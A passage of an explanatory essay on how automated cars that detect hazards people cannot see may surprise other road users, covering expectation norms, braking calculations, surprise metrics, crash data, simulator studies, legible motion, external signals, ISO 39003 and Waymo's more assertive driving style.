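The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of belief about how others behave. An empirical expectation is a belief that people will act in a certain way, usually based on having watched them do so. A normative expectation is a belief that they ought to act in a certain way. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues apply the distinction to traffic. People expect from experience that some drivers are drunk, since 30% of the drivers who died in American crashes in 2022 had a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, but they still think drivers ought to be sober. The two expectations almost coincide for infant car seats. A 2021 study found that 98.8% of children under one were in a car seat.

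A normative expectation can exist without a law. In September 1899, a car in New York hit Henry Hale Bliss, who had just stepped off a streetcar. He became the first person to die in an American car crash. The car was passing unusually close to the streetcar because a truck parked on the right had left the driver little room. New York had no traffic code until 1903, and a court acquitted the driver. Even so, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue that the driver should have slowed down and expected passengers to step out.

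Bicchieri adds that normative expectations are reciprocal: each person expects others to follow the rule and believes that they expect the same in return. Strangers on a road meet these expectations mainly because they find them reasonable. Sometimes no shared expectation has formed, as with hands-free phone calls while driving. In an American survey, 19% of respondents thought these calls were dangerous, while 42% supported a law against them.

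Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add furtherance expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve traffic, whether or not anyone does it yet. In their example of a minor freeway collision, a driver may expect from experience that the other party will flee, while the norm is for both to pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police forces think it would be safer for both to leave at the next exit, if the cars still run, because stopping beside fast traffic risks a second crash. If enough drivers did this, it could become the norm. The kinds of expectation can also overlap. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* points out that people ought to drive sober and that doing so would also make the roads better.

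### Drivership and roadmanship

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call good driving "Drivership" and define it as meeting society's expectations of how drivers should behave, within the limits of what is physically and technically possible. For example, the average passenger car needs 132 feet (40 m) to stop from 60 mph, so nobody can reasonably expect it to stop in 75 feet. Only norms that most people share, and that last without outside pressure, count towards Drivership. The concept also covers courtesy, but safety comes first, so a driver can meet the standard while being a little rude but not while being unsafe.

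The idea grew out of "roadmanship". *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) proposed the concept at RAND after Uber's self-driving unit asked for help measuring safety. Roadmanship, which covers only safety, is the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create, even if the best response breaks a traffic rule. RAND wanted a measure that would reward predictability, reflect both official and unofficial rules of the road, and distinguish the driver who starts a dangerous situation from the one who responds to it. Most existing measures don't make that last distinction. A count of hard braking, for instance, treats a driver who brakes to save a pedestrian the same as one who brakes out of carelessness.

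A perception gap makes it harder to tell who started a situation. When an automated car brakes for a pedestrian whom the driver behind cannot see, the car seems to that driver to be creating a hazard, even though its sensor log records the pedestrian it was responding to. Any measure that relies on witnesses will therefore tend to overstate the car's fault. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a related problem with insurance premiums based on how often a driver brakes hard. Customers may come to feel that they should avoid hard braking, although it is a common way to prevent a collision.

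### What people expect at the junction

People who have watched human drivers at blind corners will mostly expect the robotaxi to edge out until a person in the driver's seat could see along the road. They have probably also seen drivers risk turning before they can see, so an immediate turn is not unheard of, but it looks reckless.

The normative expectation depends on how one reads the British advice to stop, edge forward and keep looking. Read literally, the advice applies to every driver, and the robotaxi ignores it. Read by its purpose, which is to keep drivers from entering a road before they know what is on it, the robotaxi complies because it knows this before it moves. Under the same advice, drivers should not make other road users change speed or direction. An immediate turn that makes the cyclist brake therefore fails to meet the expectation under either reading, even if the lane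 was empty.

People who want to improve traffic could disagree too. One might favour the immediate turn, because a car that edges forward leaves its bonnet in the lane for several seconds and holds up the queue behind it. Another might want cars that see more than the people around them to move predictably, so that the cyclist never has to guess what they will do.

Drivership does not yet settle the matter, because it rests on widely shared norms and few people have formed a view on how a machine that can see over parked cars ought to behave. Until they do, most will presumably hold the robotaxi to the norm for human drivers. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles, calls for driving that is "optically" correct, which seems to mean that it should look right to others. They say the standard gives no guidance for cases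 where the driving that looks right is not the safest.

### Why surprise can be dangerous

People on the road plan their movements by predicting what others will do, and they base those predictions on what they can see. A car that acts on information they lack may surprise them. If they have left too little room to recover, they may crash, even though the car was right about the part of the road they couldn't see.

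Drivers often rely on prediction, but not always. A driver following one second behind another car could not stop in time if that car hit a wall, and is counting on that not happening. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) quotes a 1980 definition of a traffic conflict that begins with one road user doing something "atypical or unusual" that endangers another. However, a driver looking at a phone can run into a car that brakes normally, and a driver who stays four seconds back hardly needs to predict at all.

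People predict from what they know as well as from what they can see. Drivers often take brake lights ahead as a sign of a hazard they cannot see. In a city full of robotaxis, people could similarly learn that the cars pull out immediately only when the lane is clear. But they would need a consistent pattern to learn from, and Fowler could not find one.

A car can act on hidden information without surprising anybody. The pedestrian on the far side of the main road can see the empty lane and may well expect the turn. Human drivers also acted on information that others lacked long before lidar, since the driver in front nearly always sees more of the road ahead than the driver behind. Those actions could already surprise people, and an automated car's perception gap probably makes such surprises larger or more frequent. The gap can also prevent surprises, because a car that detects a hazard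 early can respond early and gently.

Whether a surprise leads to a crash depends on how much room people have. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, all of Waymo, cite research in which sudden evasive actions identified conflicts with pedestrians better than measures of closeness did. This supports a link between surprise and danger, but it does not show which causes which, because people usually swerve after a conflict has begun. Closeness without surprise is often harmless. For example, a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car is in little danger, having planned the manoeuvre.

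One could object that an action that causes a crash cannot have been correct. The robotaxi's sensors detect the cyclist as well as the empty lane, and a careful driver with that evidence would allow for the cyclist's likely reaction, so the turn was unsafe even though the lane was clear. This objection seems right whenever the system could have foreseen the reaction. It is less convincing when the person was outside the sensors' view, or when the system could not tell what that person had seen. In practice, checking that a turn is safe includes considering how people nearby may react, as well as checking that the lane is clear.

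### Two cars braking

Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 15 m between them, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The lead car is automated, and its roof lidar detects a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked car. The parked car hides the pedestrian from the driver behind.

If both cars brake equally hard, they need the same braking distance. The follower therefore needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before its brakes act, which is 15 m/s × 1.5 s = 22.5 m. The actual gap is 7.5 m too short. With both cars braking at 6 m/s², the follower hits the lead car about 2.4 seconds after the lead car started braking. By then the lead car has almost stopped, and the follower is going 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster.

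Gentler braking by the lead car does not help if the follower brakes just as gently, because the 22.5 m depends only on speed and reaction time. It helps because the follower can then brake harder than the car in front. If the gap is *D*, the speed *v*, the reaction time *r* and the lead car's braking rate *b*, the follower avoids a collision here by braking at a rate of at least

v² / [2(D + v²/(2b) − vr)].

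| Lead car's braking rate | Distance it needs to stop | Braking rate the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 19 m | 10 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 38 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 56 m | 2.3 m/s² |

In the top row, the follower would need more grip than even a dry road offers, so it cannot avoid the crash. In the middle row, moderately firm braking is enough. To brake at 3 m/s² instead of 6 and still stop at the same place, the lead car has to start braking about 19 m earlier, which takes 1.25 seconds to cover at this speed. A system with this much extra warning can protect both the pedestrian and the driver behind if it brakes early, but it loses that advantage if it waits until it is certain and then brakes hard.

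Early braking also carries risks. The driver behind sees a car slowing for no visible reason and may pull out to overtake, straight towards the pedestrian. A system that slows for every faint detection will often slow for nothing, and drivers may learn to ignore it. When the warning comes late, the car should still brake as hard as it must, since hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than a rear-end collision. Under RSS, the follower would be responsible for that collision because they kept too short a distance. That may settle the insurance claim, but passengers in the lead car could still be hurt.

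### Measuring surprise

Developers who want cars to avoid startling people need a way to measure surprise. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues start from a machine-learning model, trained on recorded traffic, that assigns probabilities to the positions a road user might occupy a moment later. The simplest existing measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, −log P(x).

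Surprisal has two drawbacks. Even the likeliest outcome gets a score above zero, whereas participants in an earlier experiment reported no surprise when the most expected thing happened. And since position is continuous, the score depends on how finely one divides up the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose "Residual Information", which compares the observed outcome with the likeliest one:

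log(P(likeliest outcome) / P(observed outcome)).

Suppose the cyclist at the junction cannot see the lane behind the parked car, but the pedestrian opposite can. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| What the robotaxi does next | Cyclist's probability | Cyclist's surprise | Pedestrian's probability | Pedestrian's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edges forward** | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
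| **Keeps waiting** | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| **Turns at once** | 0.02 | 3.4 | 0.60 | 0 |

The immediate turn scores 3.4 for the cyclist and zero for the pedestrian, who would be more surprised if the robotaxi kept waiting. The scores also depend on how confident people were in their expectations. If the cyclist had thought all three actions about equally likely, none would have been very surprising. A robotaxi that nearly always edges forward will therefore surprise people more when it doesn't.

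Their other measure, "Antithesis", compares the model's predictions before and after new evidence. It counts only outcomes that were unexpected beforehand and have since become more likely. For each of these, it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then adds up the results. Suppose a car on a highway has its indicator on, and the driver behind gives it an even chance of changing lanes. If the car begins to move over and the probability rises to 95%, the driver behind has learnt something but is not surprised. Bayesian surprise, an older measure that counts any change of belief, gives 0.49, while Antithesis gives zero.

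Suppose the driver behind thinks the car ahead has a 90% chance of keeping its speed, an 8% chance of slowing gently and a 2% chance of braking hard. The brake lights come on, the car's nose dips, and the probabilities become 10%, 30% and 60%. Antithesis rises to about 2.4. Sudden braking changes where a car will be in two seconds well before it changes where the car is now, so Antithesis can register some surprises earlier than Residual Information.

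The researchers tried the measures on two real events recorded by Waymo's cars. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another. In the second, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn with a vehicle behind it. The researchers chose events they already considered surprising and did not ask the drivers involved how surprised they were. The height of the peaks also varied with how far back the older prediction was made. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues reasonably call the work a proof of concept. They suggest that developers could use such measures to evaluate driving afterwards or build them into the car's software.

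When there is a perception gap, the accuracy of the surprise measure depends on how well it models what the other person can see. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues stress that surprise always depends on the observer, but their model bases its predictions on what a Waymo's sensors recorded. If the recording includes the pedestrian behind the parked car, the model may expect the lead car to brake and give the braking a low surprise score, even though the driver behind is very surprised. To estimate that driver's surprise, engineers would have to remove from the model's input everything the driver could not see.

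### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

If automated cars often surprised the drivers behind them, we would expect many rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis of California reports from 2014 to 2017 in which most crashes involved another vehicle hitting the back of an automated car that was stopped or nearly stopped. This seems consistent with surprise, but the reports did not show whether human drivers in the same places would have done better.

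Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made that comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. They covered about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars travelled from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes then, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas.

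| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit the vehicle ahead** | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| **Hit from behind** | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 22 crashes of each kind. Other drivers ran into them 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although with only 13 crashes, the interval just includes no difference. This counts against the idea that Waymo's cars are generally hazardous to follow. Surprise could still have caused some of the 13 crashes, because smooth driving could prevent more rear-end crashes than unexpected braking adds. The roads were also not perfectly matched, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared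 with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Teoh and colleagues judged which vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash, which is not the same as legal liability. Across all companies, and including cars with safety drivers, they found 53 front-to-rear crashes that met their reporting test. The automated vehicle hit another vehicle in 3 of these and was a definite or possible primary contributor in 7. In at least 4 crashes, therefore, the automated vehicle may have been the primary contributor even though it did not hit another vehicle. Abrupt braking is an obvious possible cause, but the published totals do not include causes.

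The companies write the descriptions, which may bias such judgements in their favour. Jang used a language model to read similar descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The contact data showed that the automated vehicle struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Teoh and colleagues may have done better because they read the descriptions themselves and required at least two of the three readers to agree, but they worked from the same kind of text.

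Jang covers every company that files federal crash reports, including those that do not publish their mileage. Because crash rates require mileage, Jang instead divides the number of rear-end crashes in which an automated vehicle struck another vehicle by the number in which it was struck. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles in the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, it is 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Without the largest operator, it is 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

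This method assumes that the number of times others hit a vehicle reflects how much it drives. If automated cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, the ratio falls, and they look better at avoiding the car ahead than they are. Jang finds no sign of this, because automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. But a car hit while still slowing down counts as moving, so the lower share of stationary cars is compatible with more crashes during braking. The rates per mile from Teoh and colleagues are more helpful. They show that the ratio, which is similar in their data (2/13, or about 0.15), is low mainly because Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

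More recent figures cover more driving but include less information about causes. Waymo (2026) reported in June that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figure includes any injury crash in which somebody hit a Waymo after it surprised them. But if a cyclist swerves to avoid a robotaxi and falls without touching it, the fall is counted only if somebody connects it with the car and reports it.

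None of these datasets isolates the perception gap. To do so, an investigator would need to know what the automated car had detected, what the driver behind could see, and whether that driver was paying attention. The crash categories can also hide the most relevant cases. When a car brakes for a pedestrian, avoids them, and is hit from behind, Teoh and colleagues count an ordinary rear-end crash and do not record that a pedestrian was involved.

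### How other drivers judge automated cars

Experiments can control more of these factors. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* describes a merging experiment in which ten pairs of people drove in a virtual-reality simulator. One car was on the main carriageway, and the other joined from a slip road. The researchers told the participants that they would only meet each other, but software drove the other car in half of each person's 40 trials. The instructions did not mention that the cars had different colours.

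Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. One described the yellow car, which a person had driven, as normal and the automated cars as "aggressive, reckless". Participants also looked at the automated cars for significantly longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. They generally reported feeling safe less often with the automated cars when the merge was complete. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with automated cars and 3 in 400 with human drivers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

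Participants must have been responding to how the cars moved. They thought a person was driving every car, so prejudice against machines cannot easily explain their answers. Of the 13 who noticed something, seven responded by becoming more cautious, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front.

We can learn little about hidden information from this experiment, though. The two cars merged on an open road, with no parked vehicle or concealed pedestrian to give the software a reason for its actions that the participant could not see. The software may have driven badly, and one participant said that the automated cars would "slow down, skid and crash". The researchers tested a single control program, which they had to retune for their simulator. The simulated cars had no mirrors, and most participants were students or researchers at one Dutch technical university,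 with an average age of about 26.

The same paper also cites several field and simulator experiments with different results, in which drivers followed automated vehicles more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them, often because they trusted the vehicles or assumed they would be predictable. Such confidence could make a perception gap more dangerous. In the braking example, a driver who trusts the car ahead not to brake without reason might follow at 10 m instead of 15 m. Even if the car ahead then braked at only 3 m/s², the driver would have to brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

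An experiment could isolate the effect of the perception gap by having the lead car brake the same way in every trial and varying only whether the driver behind can see the pedestrian. Any difference in reaction times or crashes would come from the missing information rather than the car's driving style or reputation. Repeating the trials with the same people would show whether they learn to treat unexplained braking as a warning.

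## How designers make well-informed actions understandable

A designer who expects the robotaxi's immediate turn to alarm people can respond in four ways. The car can drive as a human would, as if it had no roof lidar. It can use the lidar's extra view only to be more careful. It can turn as soon as the lane is clear, but in a way that lets others work out early what it is doing. Or it can show people what it has detected.

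### Driving with a human's view

To drive as if it had only a person's view, the software has to estimate what someone in the driver's seat could see. It can do this by tracing lines of sight from a point about 1.2 m above the road. At the junction, the robotaxi edges forward until someone in that seat could see along the lane, even though the lidar has already shown that the lane is empty.

Designers could also copy human movements directly. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018) argued in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* that engineers had concentrated on safety and efficiency and neglected the "driving culture" around the car. They used a large database of everyday driving to measure typical behaviour so that designers could match it. But a car built on human averages would also copy unsafe habits, such as most people's habit of driving past parked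 vans too fast to stop for someone stepping out.

Some evidence for human-like driving comes from Tesla owners testing a partly automated system. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined remarks about safety and trust in interviews with 99 of these drivers, and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted or expected. The car had departed from drivers' expectations on all 37 occasions when they described feeling unsafe, but also on 13 of the 54 when they felt safe. Unexpected behaviour therefore seems to be common when drivers feel alarmed, though it does not always alarm them. The drivers had volunteered to test the software, and some felt safe only because they could take over quickly, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

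The main drawback of edging forward is the time it takes. If it takes five seconds and the hidden lane is clear on 95 of every 100 turns, the robotaxi uses nearly eight minutes per hundred turns getting a view it already has. The delay has some benefit, because the sensors on the car's front corners scan the lane a second time and may show that it was wrongly judged clear. However, edging forward can also mislead a cyclist, who may take it as a sign that the car is still checking the lane and overestimate the time available to pass in front.

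### Using the extra view only for caution

Under a caution-only policy, the software plans each manoeuvre twice, once with everything the sensors detect and once with only what a person could see, and carries out the more careful plan. If the lidar detects the unlit cyclist, the robotaxi waits where a person would have gone. If the lidar shows an empty lane that a person could not see, the robotaxi still edges forward as a person would.

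This policy also limits speed. If a person could see 20 m of road and the sensors could see 35 m, a car that takes one second to respond would keep to 40 km/h, even if its sensors would allow it to drive at the 50 km/h limit. This would add less than four seconds over 200 m of street. A passenger might not mind, but the car would delay everyone behind it by the same amount.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. The passenger had to be on time for an important meeting, the road markings forbade overtaking, and the opposite lane was empty. The experts consistently put safety before speed but were flexible about the traffic rule. Someone who puts safety first could still let the car overtake once its sensors had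 covered the whole opposite lane, so the finding does not quite endorse caution-only driving.

Caution can also cause problems. ISO (2023) predicts in ISO 39003, its ethics standard for automated vehicles, that pedestrians in busy places will soon learn that if they refuse to give way, a car that avoids risk always will. Braking accounted for 21 of the 37 occasions on which the Tesla drivers felt unsafe, although this category may include braking too late as well as too suddenly. A car that brakes for a pedestrian also surprises the driver behind if that driver cannot see the pedestrian.

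A caution-only car could reduce such surprises by waiting until everyone can see the hazard, much as automatic recovery systems in fighter aircraft delay their intervention. But it would then lose the early warning that lets it brake gently. The careful action is also not always obvious. Changing lanes early to avoid distant debris is safer for a truck, but the driver behind may see the lane change as an unnecessary risk.

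### Movement that others can read

A car that acts on things the people around it can't see can still try to make its intentions clear through how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers often confuse. Motion is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes the first as an inference from goal to action and the second as an inference from action to goal.

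Both definitions assume that observers expect efficient movement. Give every path a cost *C*, such as its length. The probability that an observer expects a given path to a known goal is then proportional to exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For an observer who has seen only part of the path, from the start *S* to the current position *Q*, the probability of a goal *G* is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

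Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given point. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when one compares them, leaving how much closer the movement has brought the robot to each goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the path, with more weight on the early part because an observer benefits most from an early clue.

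Suppose a driverless car in an empty car park is heading for one of two free bays. Both are 20 m ahead, one 2 m to the left and the other 2 m to the right. A pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to be heading for either bay, and each metre of driving carries a penalty of 1. The car's goal is the right-hand bay, and it can drive straight there or swing out to the right first.

| Car's position after 10 m of forward progress | Pedestrian's probability for the right-hand bay | Extra distance | Likelihood of the path, compared with the direct one |
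|---|---|---|---|
| **1 m to the right (direct path)** | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| **3 m to the right** | 76% | 0.4 m | 0.68 |
| **10 m to the right** | 94% | 6.8 m | 0.001 |

The path in the middle row is more legible than the direct one but less predictable. An observer can tell the goal sooner because the path takes the car farther from the left-hand bay, but someone who already knew the goal would wonder why the car hadn't driven straight there.

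The formula fails in the bottom row. It gives the wide swing the best odds because it considers only two goals, whereas a real pedestrian would probably conclude that the car was leaving or had a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far their robot could depart from the expected path. In tests with people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made its goal significantly clearer, but exaggeration beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

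These experiments concerned robots working near people, but drivers use similar signals. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly, but drew back when it braked harshly. Slowing earlier than necessary is slightly less efficient, but it shows pedestrians that the car will stop.

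At the junction, the robotaxi could indicate early, start gently and keep moving without pausing. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², it takes 2 seconds to move its first 2 m instead of about 1.3, which gives the cyclist an extra 0.7 seconds to respond. But it also spends longer in the lane, because it needs 4 seconds to cover 8 m instead of 2.5. The gentle start is therefore a good choice only if the lidar has covered the lane far enough beyond the junction that no fast car could arrive from outside the sensors' range during the turn.

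Perception gaps complicate the calculation, because the observer may be wrong about the costs. For example, a robotaxi might move a metre to the left because its lidar has detected a child behind a parked van. A driver following it sees no reason to leave the direct path and may infer that the robotaxi is about to turn left. To make its movement legible, the software would have to estimate the costs as they appear to that driver. There may also be several observers with different views. In a later journal paper, Dragan and Srinivasa say that producing legible motion in real time in complex situations remains a challenge.

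Legible movement also shows only the goal. The cyclist can tell from a smooth, early start that the robotaxi is going to turn, and can brake in time. But the passenger already knew the car would turn, and can't tell from its movement whether the lane is empty.

### Showing passengers what the system detects

Robotaxi screens already show a simple live picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. At the junction, the robotaxi could reassure the passenger by including the lane behind the parked car in this picture and adding a short text or voice message that the lane is clear. The message has to come before the turn, because halfway through it the passenger will already have been frightened.

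One of the Tesla drivers described coming to trust such messages. The car would announce that it was changing to a faster lane, and although the new lane didn't look faster to the driver, about ten seconds later it was. This happened so often that the driver decided it couldn't be a coincidence. This is one person's account, but it suggests why explanations may work better when people can check them afterwards. The robotaxi's passenger can make a similar check as the car pulls out and the empty lane comes into view.

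When a system and its operator disagree about what to do, the operator may feel less in control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator with a partly automated car that overtook slower traffic. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, and the driver had to correct it. The harder the driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants also said that mismatched intentions reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance through the wheel increased it when it matched their intentions.

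George and colleagues recommend that cars communicate their intentions by touch, sight or sound. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared two ways of sharing the steering and did not compare driving with and without an explanation. They treat the results as preliminary. All the participants were aged 23 to 36 and were students or researchers from one Dutch university's community.

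In that experiment, the driver could see something that the system had missed. A screen could have helped there too, because a motorcyclist who is visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen is a clear warning. Passengers at the junction cannot make this comparison, because the parked car hides the lane from them. If the system has produced a false clear, the screen will also show an empty lane, since the picture comes from the same software, and would wrongly reassure the passenger. Designers could reduce this risk by shading areas the sensors have not covered, so that unknown road does not look empty.

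### Signals to people outside

Pedestrians and cyclists cannot see the passenger's screen, so many designers have proposed lights, displays and sounds on the outside of the car. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on these designs. Lights and displays were the most common. Others included animated eyes and crossings projected onto the road. Researchers broadly agree that the most useful signals are simple visual ones that show what the car is going to do, but they still disagree about whether cars need external signals at all.

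Lyu and colleagues tested several changes to a car's appearance. Sixty people, aged 18 to 27, watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a road without a crossing and pressed a key when they would start to cross. In half of the trials, the car began braking after 3 seconds and stopped at 8 seconds, 4 m short of the participant. In the other half, it drove past without slowing. The researchers added each new feature to the previous ones, so the car with a roof sensor also had a text label identifying it as automated.

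| Appearance of the car that stopped | Average time before deciding to cross | Clarity of the car's message, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible human driver** | 8.61 s | 7.5 |
| **No driver** | 8.62 s | 7.2 |
| **No driver, text label** | 8.61 s | 7.1 |
| **Text label and roof sensor** | 8.65 s | 7.4 |
| **Text label, roof sensor and display in the grille** | 7.52 s | 8.7 |

The roof sensor changed the decision time by less than 0.05 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the roof in only about 8% of trials, which may be one reason. Pedestrians therefore learn little about the robotaxi's extra view from seeing the sensor that provides it. The text label made no difference to decision times either, although more than 65% of participants later rated it as important. The label and the sensor drew extra glances to the car that could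 have gone to other traffic.

The display showed a flashing pedestrian symbol when the car was stopping, and participants decided about 1.1 seconds sooner. They typically set off about half a second before the car had stopped, rather than waiting until it had stopped as they did with the other designs. Setting off early saves time if the signal is right, but the pedestrian is already in the road if the car then fails to stop or another car is coming in the next lane.

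The car's movement affected participants' decisions to cross much more than anything attached to it. When the car did not slow down, participants waited for it to pass in 92% of trials. When it stopped, they crossed in front of it in more than 90%. When the car did not stop, its display showed a flashing symbol of an automated vehicle. Participants rated this car's message as clearer than that of cars without a display, yet slightly more of them crossed in front of it. People can evidently feel sure they have understood a signal when they haven't.

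It is unclear how well these results carry over to real streets. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review in which virtual-reality studies tended to find clear benefits from outside signals, while tests with physical prototypes gave more mixed results. Of the 620 publications, only 10 involved automated vehicles on real roads, and only 13 examined visibility conditions such as darkness and blind spots. The benefits are therefore least certain in these conditions, where a perception gap is most likely.

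Crowded streets add another difficulty because other people can see a signal meant for one pedestrian. It is safer for a car to announce its own action than to tell a pedestrian to cross, since its sensors may have missed something in another lane. The message "Stopping" remains true whatever other cars do, as long as the car itself stops.

Some companies have already put signals on the road. Waymo has tried a display dome on its roofs, and Mercedes-Benz has obtained approval for turquoise lights that show when its automated system is driving, but not what the system has detected. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) offers guidance on designing visual signals for people with different experience and abilities, including children. Toyota, whose research centre contributed to the guidance, adds that people can also read a vehicle's movement, which may make some of the extra hardware unnecessary. Lyu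 and colleagues' experiment supports this view, but adding a good display still saved about a second compared with movement alone.

### When the safest action looks wrong

ISO 39003 calls for "optically" correct driving in a passage about obeying traffic laws and behaving respectfully even when nobody is watching, such as in the middle of the night, so this seems to apply to empty streets as well as busy ones. The standard also states that a car should be "unsurprising to others" and should change lanes only for a comprehensible reason. When there is a perception gap, a reason that is clear from the car's sensor data may not be clear to people nearby.

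Fraade-Blanar and colleagues object that the standard leaves conflicts between looking right and being safe unresolved, and its text supports their objection. Under one policy, cars should limit harm to others even if this means breaking a traffic law. The standard derives this policy from the principle of being unsurprising. Yet it explains that same principle by adding that cars should not act illegally, because other people cannot foresee illegal acts.

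The standard gives a partial answer. It says cars should not brake in ways that make pedestrians or cyclists feel unsafe, except in unpredictable emergencies, an exception that would surely cover braking hard for a child behind a parked van. In a passage about vehicles that cannot continue normally, it also recommends that a car that has to act unpredictably "overact in communication". Another principle says a vehicle should be able to indicate its "belief state", which at the junction would mean showing that it had found the lane empty.

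Designers who have to choose a manoeuvre still need a way to rank these aims, though a defender could also reply that ISO never set out to provide one. According to its scope clause, ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), usually called ISO 39003, sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions. It also covers only vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere, which today's robotaxis cannot.

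The emergency exception is little help at the junction, because nothing there is urgent. If turning immediately only saves time, the robotaxi can spend a few extra seconds edging forward so that it looks careful. The choice is harder if turning immediately is also slightly safer because edging forward leaves the car's bonnet in the lane. The standard also says that cars should not "inch" aggressively into the space where a pedestrian or cyclist feels safe, so edging forward may look careful to the passenger but threatening to the cyclist. Rules about appearances can't show how often each movement makes someone brake or swerve, so designers would need to measure it.

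### Waymo's more assertive cars

In 2025, Waymo changed the driving style of its cars, which San Franciscans had known for years as exceptionally polite. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal in December that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck blocking the lane, as a human driver would.

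This fits human-like driving best, provided the driver being imitated is a confident local rather than a cautious one. It moves away from caution-only driving, whose drawbacks Ludwick was describing. The delivery truck example does not depend on a perception gap, since everyone can see why the car is crossing the line. Waymo did not say whether its cars also use their extra view to accept smaller gaps or turn sooner, so its statements do not show how the cars would behave at the junction.

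Assertive driving could also be easier to understand, because a car that goes promptly is easier to interpret than one that keeps hesitating. People in San Francisco had mixed reactions. A Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had walked past its front. Its sensors had presumably located him precisely, but he was "taken off guard" and guessed, correctly, that Waymo had made the cars more aggressive. Another resident, Sophia Yen, saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so, which did not seem to match local habits.

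The change itself probably caused part of the surprise. People had learnt from experience that Waymos would give way, and a software update can make that expectation wrong across a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers become bolder at different times.

Some people also do things when driving that they would not yet accept from an automated car. Cossette Drossler rolls through stop signs when it is safe and dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that stops on an empty street, but does not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Drossler had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

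## Comparing the machine with a careful human driver

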